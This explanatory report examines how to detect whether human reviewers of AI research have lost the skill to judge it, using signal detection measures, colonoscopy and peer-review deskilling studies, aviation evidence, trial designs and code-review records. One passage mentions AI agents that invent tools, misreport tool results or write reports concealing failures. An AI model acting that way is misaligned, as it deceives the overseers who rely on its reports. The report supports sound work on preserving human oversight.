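# How to detect whether human reviewers of AI research have lost the skill to judge it

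## What reviewing skill is and how it is scored

AI research is the work of building AI systems, improving them and making them safe. A reviewer is anyone who decides whether a conclusion from that research is sound enough to rely on, such as an engineer who approves a change to a training program, a team lead who accepts the result of a safety experiment, or a referee for a scientific conference. Reviewers have mostly learned to spot bad research by doing research. AI systems now do a large part of it, and people who stop doing research may lose the ability to see what is wrong with it, possibly without noticing. To find out whether that has happened, an employer needs to define the ability and score it.

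### Who reviews, and how much of the work AI does

Much of the reviewing happens inside the companies that build the most capable models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, Google's share was 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent by autumn 2025, and human developers review the code afterwards. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the company's share at more than 80 percent in May 2026, with nearly all of the rise since early 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says that lines of code overstate the real gain.

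The September 2026 figures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* cover the rest of research as well as code. In August the company's model, Claude, "led" 26 percent of its research and development. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work and ran with full autonomy in none of it. Bodkin and colleagues quote the definition of leading as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects and approves. They point out that this definition does not require the person to understand the work.

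The share that Claude led had been under 1 percent in February. To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude assign each task a level of automation, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Because an AI system did the grading, 26 percent is a rough estimate at best, but the steep rise since February is harder to dismiss.

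OpenAI instead compares the effort of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) with human labour. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. People also still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

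That judging is increasingly second-hand. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the codebase before they are merged, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Scientific conferences, meanwhile, have trouble finding enough people to judge submissions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that submissions to ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, rose by 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews against each other, grew by only 31.9 percent. The conference more than doubled its list of reviewers, partly by requiring authors to review, but the size of that list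 doesn't measure how well any of them can review.

### Doing research, judging results and judging proposals

Carrying out research and judging it are different activities. Gan and Gan describe an earlier study that separated execution from evaluation across 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET, a catalogue of American occupations. Execution means producing a first version of some output, and evaluation means judging whether the output is correct and fit for use. The study classified tasks and did not measure anyone's ability to do them. How much skill at evaluation depends on practice at execution is an open question. Someone who has debugged many training runs knows where training runs go wrong, but Gan and Gan allow that simulations or well-designed exercises might teach the same thing.

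Reviewers also make two kinds of judgment, which people in the field tend to conflate. One is whether a result is correct, and the other is whether the work is worth continuing. For example, a claim that a new training method halves the rate at which a model deceives its users may be wrong for a definite reason, such as a comparison model that had less training or some test questions that leaked into the training data. But competent people can disagree about whether the method deserves another three months of work, and nobody can settle that at the time of the review. Anthropic puts both kinds under "research taste and judgment", an area where it thinks people still have the advantage and in which it includes choosing problems, knowing which results to trust, and recognising a dead end.

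A test of correctness can use items whose answers are already known, but a test of judgement about proposals has to take its answers from hindsight or from other experts. Anthropic used hindsight to test its models on choosing the next step in an investigation. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed the models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, decide whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model won 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, so the figure can't be used to rank people against models. Hindsight also shows only the results of the path that someone took.

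Evaluative skill here means the ability to tell sound research from flawed research and to say what the flaw is. A reviewer could keep this skill and lose the sense of which research is worth doing, or the reverse.

### Lost skill, and other reasons for missing errors

A reviewer has lost skill if they are worse than they used to be at telling sound research from flawed research when working unaided (without an AI system or other automated checker), with enough time, and on work of the same kind and difficulty. Each condition excludes a cause of missed errors other than lost skill.

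The words "than they once did" exclude people who never had the skill. Shen and Tamkin ran randomised experiments in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. According to Bodkin and colleagues, using AI impaired the developers' grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and did not make them significantly faster on average. These experiments studied learning, and Gan and Gan rightly do not use them to estimate how fast an established skill decays. A recruit who has always worked through AI agents may score as badly as a veteran whose skill has declined. Only an earlier score can distinguish them, which matters because the recruit needs teaching, while the veteran may need only practice.

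Automation bias is accepting an automated checker's verdict instead of examining the work oneself. The reviewer could have found the flaw but did not look. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Gan and Gan, found that both experts and novices do this and that training or instructions have not prevented it. The most direct recent evidence is a randomised trial in data analysis, reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Fifty professional analysts worked with an AI coding agent randomly assigned to favour one option or another, and they chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. These decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so the figure measures deference rather than missed errors.

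Reviewers may also judge poorly because they are tired or have too much to read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face constant requests from an agent stop paying close attention to what they approve. The laboratories do face this pressure. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, a report on Anthropic's own workplace, 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. An overloaded reviewer should recover with a lighter queue or a free morning, but one who has lost the skill will not.

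The work may also have become harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues mention agents that invent tools, misreport what a tool returned, or write reports that conceal failures, all in fluent prose that readers take for a sign of accuracy. In commercial software, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI agents and found that reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. That pattern fits harder work, poorer work or more work better than it fits reviewers who have stopped noticing problems. If difficulty is the cause, scores on new material should fall for everyone, including people who still do research by hand, while scores on old material should stay steady.

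Gan and Gan distinguish one more case, in which an expert lacks the context to judge a project because they have not been following it. A briefing solves this problem. In practice, one cause leads to another. An overloaded reviewer relies on the checker, gets less practice as a result, and may actually have lost the skill after a year or two.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 flawed analyses and 100 sound ones in random order and flags those that seem wrong. The hit rate is the share of flawed analyses flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound analyses flagged. The two rates are needed together, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

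Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for radar and hearing tests, combines the two. It assumes that every item raises some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, and that these degrees form one bell curve for sound items and a second, of the same width but centered higher, for flawed items. The reviewer flags every item whose suspicion level exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If a reviewer cannot tell flawed items from sound ones, the curves coincide and d′ is zero.

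Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but the two rates are enough to recover the distance:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has a proportion p of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The subtraction works because it removes the threshold. We can place the middle of the sound curve at 0, the middle of the flawed curve at d′ and the threshold at k. The false-alarm rate is the share of the sound curve above k, so z(false-alarm rate) is −k. The hit rate is the share of the flawed curve above k, so z(hit rate) is d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second cancels k and leaves d′.

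Suppose the reviewer flags 80 of the flawed analyses and 10 of the sound ones, then takes a comparable test a year later. Here are two possible results of the second test.

| | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.1 |
| A year later, first case | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.5 |
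| A year later, second case | 60 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.25 | −2.05 | 2.3 |

In both cases the reviewer now catches 60 flawed analyses instead of 80, so an employer who counted only missed flaws could not tell the cases apart. In the first case the reviewer has lost skill. The threshold is still 1.28 standard deviations above the middle of the sound curve, but the flawed curve has moved closer to the sound one. In the second case the threshold has moved up to 2.05, and the reviewer discriminates as well as before (with 100 items of each kind, the difference between 2.1 and 2.3 is well within chance). This reviewer now wants stronger grounds before objecting, perhaps because objections hold up releases. Twice as many flawed analyses get through in both cases, but retraining would not help the second reviewer, who needs to be told to object more readily.

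Moving a reviewer's threshold for flagging errors can change the hit rate a great deal, even when skill stays the same. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, low-skill reviewers working without their automated checker caught 21.5 percent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and 50.6 percent at a false-alarm rate of 20 percent.

A rate of exactly 0 or 100 percent has no finite z, so the usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of items flagged and 1 to the total before dividing. d′ also doesn't measure the second half of evaluative skill, which is saying what the flaw is. A reviewer may flag the right analysis for the wrong reason, so it makes sense to also record the share of hits in which the reviewer named the real flaw.

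### When the two curves differ in width

The formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide (equal variances). This is doubtful for research, because some flaws are obvious and others are buried deep in the files, so suspicion probably varies more among flawed analyses than among sound ones. If it does, d′ changes as the threshold moves.

Suppose the flawed curve is a quarter wider than the sound one, and the reviewer again starts from 80 hits and 10 false alarms. If the reviewer only raises the threshold until false alarms fall to 2, hits fall to about 59, and the d′ given by the formula rises from 2.1 to 2.3. The apparent gain in the second case above is about what a wider curve would produce with no change in the reviewer's skill.

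To check the assumption, the examiner asks reviewers to grade their suspicion, on a six-point scale for instance, in place of a plain yes or no. Each step on the scale then serves as a threshold with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. Plotted as z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate), the points should fall on a straight line, and its slope, s, is the width of the sound curve divided by that of the flawed one. A slope of 1 means equal widths. If the slope differs from 1, Gan and Gan advise replacing d′ with an index that allows for unequal variances. The common choice is

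dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

which turns back into d′ when s is 1. With a flawed curve a quarter wider, s is 0.8, and the three tests in the table score 2.06, 1.41 and 2.09. The loss of skill survives the correction and the spurious gain disappears.

### Why the reviewer must work unaided

A good checker can almost completely mask a reviewer's weakness. If the two draw on independent evidence and the reviewer makes full use of both, the pair's d′² is the sum of the reviewer's d′² and the checker's. If the reviewer in the table has a checker with a d′ of 4, the pair's d′ is about 4.5 before the loss of skill and about 4.3 afterwards. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the pair's misses rise from about 6 to about 13 per 10,000 flawed analyses, while the reviewer's misses when working alone rise from 2,000 to 4,000. No test of practical size would detect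 the change in the pair's performance.

Gan and Gan extend this by letting an organisation decide how much practice to pay for. In their simulation, an organisation with a mediocre checker keeps its staff in practice, and detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent when it first fails. An organisation with an excellent checker drops practice because it is no longer worth the cost. It detects 99.3 percent of errors with the checker and 21.5 percent without it, compared with about 13 percent for people with no special training. These figures come from a model whose designers chose the costs and rates of forgetting, and results in a real laboratory could differ greatly. But anyone who judged the reviewers' skill by their aided performance would rank the two organisations in the wrong order. The best-known field study of such a loss, in colonoscopy, could detect it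 only because it looked at procedures that doctors performed without AI.

An aided test is still worth running alongside the unaided one, because comparing them can expose automation bias. Gan and Gan propose scoring the reviewers alone, the checker alone, and the two together on comparable cases. If the d′² of the two together is less than the sum of their separate d′² values, either their evidence overlaps or the reviewers are not using everything they have, for example because they defer to the checker. The size of the shortfall does not show whether overlap or deference caused it, and a checker that reports only pass or fail causes some shortfall because its output is coarse.

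An unaided test made up of familiar problems will overstate how well a reviewer can handle unfamiliar ones. This matters because a checker is most likely to fail on work unlike anything its makers validated it on, and the reviewer would then have to judge that work. Switching off one checker also doesn't make a reviewer fully independent, because the reviewer and a second AI model may both be relying on the same faulty reference data.

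## How much checking skill has been seen to fall

The best-known evidence that experts check less well after working with an automated checker comes from colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals usually score doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find an adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. Many clinics now also have an AI tool that marks anything suspicious on the video during the examination.

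### Colonoscopy in Poland

Four Polish clinics installed such a tool between 25 November and 14 December 2021. After that, it switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the installation with those done without AI in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic, while the doctors were getting used to the tool. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

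Working without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations before AI was installed (226 of 795) and in 22.4 percent afterward (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain it, but the true fall could be small.

The detection rate is roughly the share of patients who have adenomas multiplied by the hit rate, which is the share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one. Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so the hit rate can't be calculated. It fell by about a fifth if adenomas were equally common in both periods, but didn't change if they were a fifth less common in the later period. The study also has no false-alarm rate, so even a real fall in the hit rate could mean that the doctors had raised their threshold for calling something an adenoma, rather than lost skill.

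The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 against 62 before, and more of them were men (45 percent, up from 38 percent). The doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and only 15 percent of younger ones. But even a drop of ten percentage points in the share of older patients would lower the detection rate by only about two points, and the larger share of men should have raised it, because men have more adenomas. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, their estimate hardly changed.

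Unrecorded differences are harder to dismiss. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The reason for the examination is missing from the records of 37 percent of all patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remained after the adjustment. She also finds it unclear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI.

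In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suspects overwork lowered the detection rate. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. But the extra patients took slots that the screening programme had left free, so the doctors may have been no busier.

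The study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends looking while drawing the camera back out. I think this is the most serious gap for anyone interested in skill, and it would be hard to fill after the fact.

Doctors who had got used to the tool may have spent less time looking on the days without it. That would harm patients just as much, but it would not be a loss of skill.

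Critics also point to secondary outcomes that did not fall significantly, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find hard to reconcile with skill loss. These outcomes are weak evidence either way. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, also a fall of a fifth, but the change was not significant at the usual cut-off (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at about 0.06 per examination, but there were only about 49 before and 41 after, too few to reveal a fall of a fifth.

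The fall was also much larger among the five women doctors, whose rate went from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall rate after the installation would have been about 26 percent. People who start unusually high, partly through luck, tend to drop back afterwards, and Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the two clinics with the highest starting rates.

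Even those who accept the fall disagree about its cause. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the tool and grew less motivated and focused without it. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks a change of habit more likely. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study it answers, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less what the tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

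### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. The trial found no decline in the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that needs no laboratory analysis. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Each doctor aimed for at least 100 examinations per phase. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000.

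| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse. Oddly, the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI in the second period than without it in the first. Either the tool did not make up for the skill they had lost, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

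The Norwegian result does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. They also gained nothing from the tool while they had it, so they may have paid it little attention and kept looking for themselves. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and any natural improvement in this group over the roughly two-year trial could have hidden a loss.

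Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and the Polish ones to timing. They measured doctors who no longer had the AI tool, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the average examination in the last phase came about four months after the average examination with AI, so a temporary effect could have worn off by then. A temporary effect would be consistent with a changed habit, although four months of unaided work might also rebuild a lost skill.

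The timing explanation fits a Japanese study less well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) covered 2021 to 2023 at one centre that had put the tool in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, doctors did some examinations without AI during a period when they or their colleagues did others with it. Across 4,712 matched examinations, unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the tool arrived kept improving in unaided examinations, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss, and the study had no group of doctors who were never exposed to the tool.

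One of the three studies found a fall. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes this Polish result as a "signal", the grade for findings that rest on a single study or on a design open to confounding. That grade seems about right, but the result still gives an idea of the size of change that a test should be able to detect. If a reviewer of AI research started with a d′ of 2.1 (80 percent hits, 10 percent false alarms) and their hit rate fell by a fifth, to 64 percent, with no change in false alarms, d′ would drop to about 1.6.

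### Fourteen years of journal reviews

Judging a manuscript is closer to reviewing AI research than searching a bowel is. Editors at the medical journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* rate every manuscript review from 1 to 5. In *Longitudinal Trends in the Performance of Scientific Peer Reviewers* (2011), Michael Callaham, the journal's editor-in-chief, and Charles McCulloch analysed nearly 15,000 of these ratings, given by 84 editors to about 1,500 reviewers between 1994 and 2008. They found that 92 percent of reviewers got worse over time and the other 8 percent improved only slightly.

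Reviewers declined slowly, by an average of 0.04 points a year, and by 0.03 for the best reviewers, according to Davis in *That Certain Age*. Earlier work had shown that editors care about a difference of half a point. Retraction Watch, which quotes the paper at length, reports that the average reviewer would have needed 12.5 years to fall that far. At the fastest recorded rate, a half-point drop would have taken 3.2 years, and only 3 percent of the reviewers who got worse would have lost that much within five years.

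A decline this slow is easy for the people running a review process to miss. Callaham (2007), in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, had told a correspondent that good reviewers on average keep producing good reviews for many years, and that "a modest proportion will deteriorate". The journal he ran graded every review, yet he missed a decline that his own data later showed in nine out of ten reviewers. The average for the whole pool stayed constant because new recruits scored higher than the reviewers they replaced. An AI company that hires quickly could likewise have a steady team average while individual reviewers' scores fall.

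The reviews probably became less useful to editors. The ratings don't depend on the reviewers' opinion of themselves, and Davis notes that the analysis allowed for differences between editors. If the editors had become stricter over the years, the average for the pool should have fallen too, unless the recruits were improving at the same pace.

But editors rate reviews without a list of the paper's flaws, so a long, orderly review that misses a fatal flaw can earn a 4, while two curt lines that identify it may earn a 2. One reader of Davis's article objected that the scores reflect how willing reviewers are to help, not how well they judge. Callaham nearly conceded this in a comment on the Retraction Watch article. He thought motivation was the key issue and said that in his own reviews he was "just not willing to articulate all my concerns" in the detail he once had. A reviewer like that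 may still see every flaw. Several readers also pointed out that senior researchers hand reviews to their students, in which case the editor is rating the student's work.

These reviewers' scores fell even though they kept reviewing throughout and had no AI tool to rely on, so the study isn't evidence about disuse either. One possible reason for the fall is that they hardly ever found out what they had missed. Raloff reports in *Peer review* that written feedback on their reviews made no difference to most of the journal's reviewers and made the poor ones worse. Mentoring raised new reviewers' scores by about a point in the first year, but the advantage was gone by the second.

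### Pilots, accountants and lack of practice

Airlines have used automation for much longer than clinics have. Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulators in 2014 and found that those who rely on automation keep their manual control fairly well but lose more of the thinking skills that manual flying requires. Margondai and colleagues list the weakened skills as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Reviewing research consists almost entirely of skills like these, so a test that only asks reviewers to carry out familiar steps, such as rerunning an analysis, could miss the skills they are most likely to have lost.

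Manual skill may decline too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Gan and Gan report that recent flying practice predicted performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. The study compared pilots with one another, so it cannot show that any one pilot got worse. But it suggests that seniority is a poor stand-in for recent practice, which is a concern for a laboratory whose most trusted reviewers were the first to stop doing experiments.

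The nearest case in office work comes from accounting. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, and his colleagues studied accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, when the accountants no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, and the tasks involved doing work rather than judging it, but the people who lost these skills were experienced.

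The standard reference on how fast people lose skills is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled studies of people who had stopped using a skill. Performance on cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy decayed faster than on physical ones. That suggests the skill of reviewing research decays relatively quickly, though reviewers seldom stop using it completely. They stop running experiments but keep reading results, and how much of the skill the reading preserves is unknown. A rate borrowed from elsewhere would not be a reliable substitute. Gan and Gan, for example, reduce capability by 10 percent per period in a worked example, but they say that both the rate and the length of the period are hypothetical.

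The trial by Shen and Tamkin studied learning rather than decay, but part of it tested the ability to find errors. Fifty-two software engineers did a basic coding task with access to web search and instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

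Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills instead of eroding them. They add that a calculator takes over only the arithmetic, while a generative AI system can also compose the argument. It is not yet known whether that difference matters for skill.

### A trial that could isolate lost skill

All the field studies of decline described here leave at least one rival cause standing, whether that is a change in the cases, in effort or in workload. Gan and Gan propose a trial to deal with this. Researchers would first test every team's unaided ability to find errors, before any team has the new checking tool. The teams would then receive the tool one after another, in random order, and everyone would take further unaided tests as the rollout went on. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design, after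 the shape that the schedule makes on paper:

| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | no tool | tool | tool | tool |
| Team B | no tool | no tool | tool | tool |
| Team C | no tool | no tool | no tool | tool |

If the work became harder in April for reasons unrelated to the tool, all three teams would be affected, and the scores of Teams B and C would show how much of the drop in Team A's score the tool did not cause. The Polish clinics had no such comparison, because all four installed the tool within three weeks of each other and the screening programme stopped soon afterwards. If they had installed it at random times over a year, the clinics still waiting for it would have shown the effect of the new mix of patients alone.

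Each test would use new items of matched difficulty, and people would have protected time to take it, so that differences in difficulty and workload don't affect the scores. A single test is too imprecise to show a modest loss in one person, so the analysis has to combine many tests or many people. Gan and Gan would also randomise whole groups of teams, so that teams with the tool don't influence those without it.

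Reduced effort is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, since a reviewer who has come to depend on a tool may also try less hard without it. Gan and Gan suggest a second random assignment that gives some teams training to replace the practice they have lost. If the trained teams' scores stay steady while the other teams' scores fall, lost practice becomes a much more likely cause. The researchers would have to record what people practised, not just what the schedule prescribed. After the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

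Gan and Gan advise against relying on observations made when the tool breaks down, though these might save an employer the expense. Whatever disabled the tool, such as a major change to the software, may also have made the errors harder to find.

No one appears to have run such a trial on reviewers of AI research or measured a decline in their skill by any other method. Gan and Gan say explicitly that the evidence from medicine and aviation does not establish that these reviewers are losing skill. The leading laboratories can also no longer run a clean version of the trial. At Anthropic, Claude already takes part in nearly all of the work, so no team can be tested before it first uses AI. A laboratory could still introduce its next automated reviewer to different teams at different times, which would measure that tool's added effect. It could also have randomly chosen teams do a few hours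 of research without AI each week and see whether they come to score higher than the other teams.

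## What ordinary review records can and cannot show

Even without a trial, a laboratory has plenty of data about its reviewers. Code review software logs who reviewed each change, what they wrote and whether they approved it, and later bug reports reveal some of what they missed. These records take little effort to collect and often go back to before AI agents did much of the work. But they also depend on things other than the reviewers' skill, above all how many flaws the work contained.

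### Errors caught per month

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 pieces of research in a month and catches 20 flawed ones. That count is the number of flawed pieces multiplied by the fraction of them the team catches, and the team knows only the product.

| Flawed pieces among 1,000 | Hit rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |

The two rows could describe the same team a year apart. If the hit rate halves while the AI system produces twice as many flaws, reviewers still catch 20 flaws a month, but six times as many get through.

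A change in the count is also hard to interpret. If catches fall from 20 to 10, the reviewers may have got worse, or a new model may be making half as many mistakes. The quality of AI work can change quickly. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. The count also varies by chance. A team that averages 20 catches a month will catch between 12 and 29 in about 19 months out of 20, even if neither its skill nor the work changes.

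The count may also include false alarms, because authors often make a requested change just to get approval, even when the objection is unfounded. The log then looks as if the reviewer had caught a real flaw. Measuring the true hit rate requires knowing which pieces are flawed, and the most direct way to know is to plant the flaws.

### Time spent reviewing

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside groups could track. One would use software to classify the activity on researchers' screens and add up the hours they spend on each kind of work, including reviewing AI output. Chan and colleagues warn that time is an imperfect guide to quality. The software also can't record how hard someone is concentrating or the thinking they do away from the computer.

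A shorter review may mean that the reviewer was careless, was an expert who works quickly, or had too much to read. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026), a software vendor's blog post, summarises a study of Anthropic's workforce that the company published in October. By August, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour of human work. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half the working week. With that much to read, even skilled people have to skim.

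Review times are more useful alongside a test of accuracy. If a laboratory logs review times and finds that its reviewers take as long as before but score lower on the test, haste is unlikely to be the reason. The Polish colonoscopy study was hard to interpret without data on time.

### Comments on open-source AI code

The largest set of review records from AI development comes from public code. Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 repositories (shared collections of code) from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they detected no AI-written changes, with October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted).

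They counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. For the reviewed changes, they counted the comments people attached to particular lines, per 1,000 lines added or deleted. They counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on any one change, to keep a few very long discussions from distorting the result.

The last two columns of this table follow from their monthly totals.

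| | Reviewed by a person | Comments per 1,000 lines | Lines per reviewed change | Comments per reviewed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 77% | 3.96 | 366 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 79% | 1.82 | 603 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 71% | 1.44 | 772 | 1.11 |

By June 2026, the comment rate had fallen to 46 percent of its early-2024 level for changes with no detected AI use, and to 36 percent for changes with detected use. The fall is far larger than chance would produce. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, the rates fell to 52 and 36 percent, so new projects joining the sample don't explain the fall.

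Much of the fall in comments per line, however, comes from longer changes. Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments per change, while the average change with no detected AI use grew by 65 percent and the average AI-assisted change was more than twice as long as changes in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues also counted lines in automatically generated files and in code copied from other projects, which few people would read closely anyway. AI may also have written some of the code in changes with no detected AI use, since some popular tools leave no trace.

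Bodkin and colleagues say only that the decline suggests reduced attention. It can't show reduced skill, because nobody knows how many of these changes were flawed. Equally skilled reviewers would write about half as many comments if they read half the lines, or if they read every line but the code had half as many faults. The analysis also did not follow individual reviewers, so newcomers who comment less could have lowered the average even if everyone else commented as much as before.

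Many review comments aren't about errors. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 comments on changes written by AI agents. Frequent themes besides correctness included documentation, code style and testing. If an automated tool now fixes style before a person looks, reviewers will leave fewer comments even if they catch as many errors as before.

Reviewers may also have moved their objections elsewhere. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that people who deal with AI-written changes often direct the agent instead of writing a separate assessment. They also found that most AI-written changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. The 71 percent in the table is not directly comparable, because Bodkin and colleagues counted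 only changes that well-known AI projects had accepted.

Another study suggests that reviewers have not generally lost interest. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people took 11.8 percent more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. AI-written changes can get more rounds of review and still get fewer comments per line if they are longer. Neither figure measures how well anyone judged the code, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise concludes that such studies show little about how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes.

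The decline in comments is still concerning. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of three large software projects, in which participation in reviews predicted how many defects turned up after release. They suggest using a drop in comments to choose which teams to examine in person, in what they call comprehension audits. They also warn that a steady comment rate doesn't show that people understand the code.

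### Interventions and approvals

AI companies publish more about how often people step in while an agent is working. At Anthropic, the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude fell steadily for a year. The company treats the decline as evidence that Claude's code works. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

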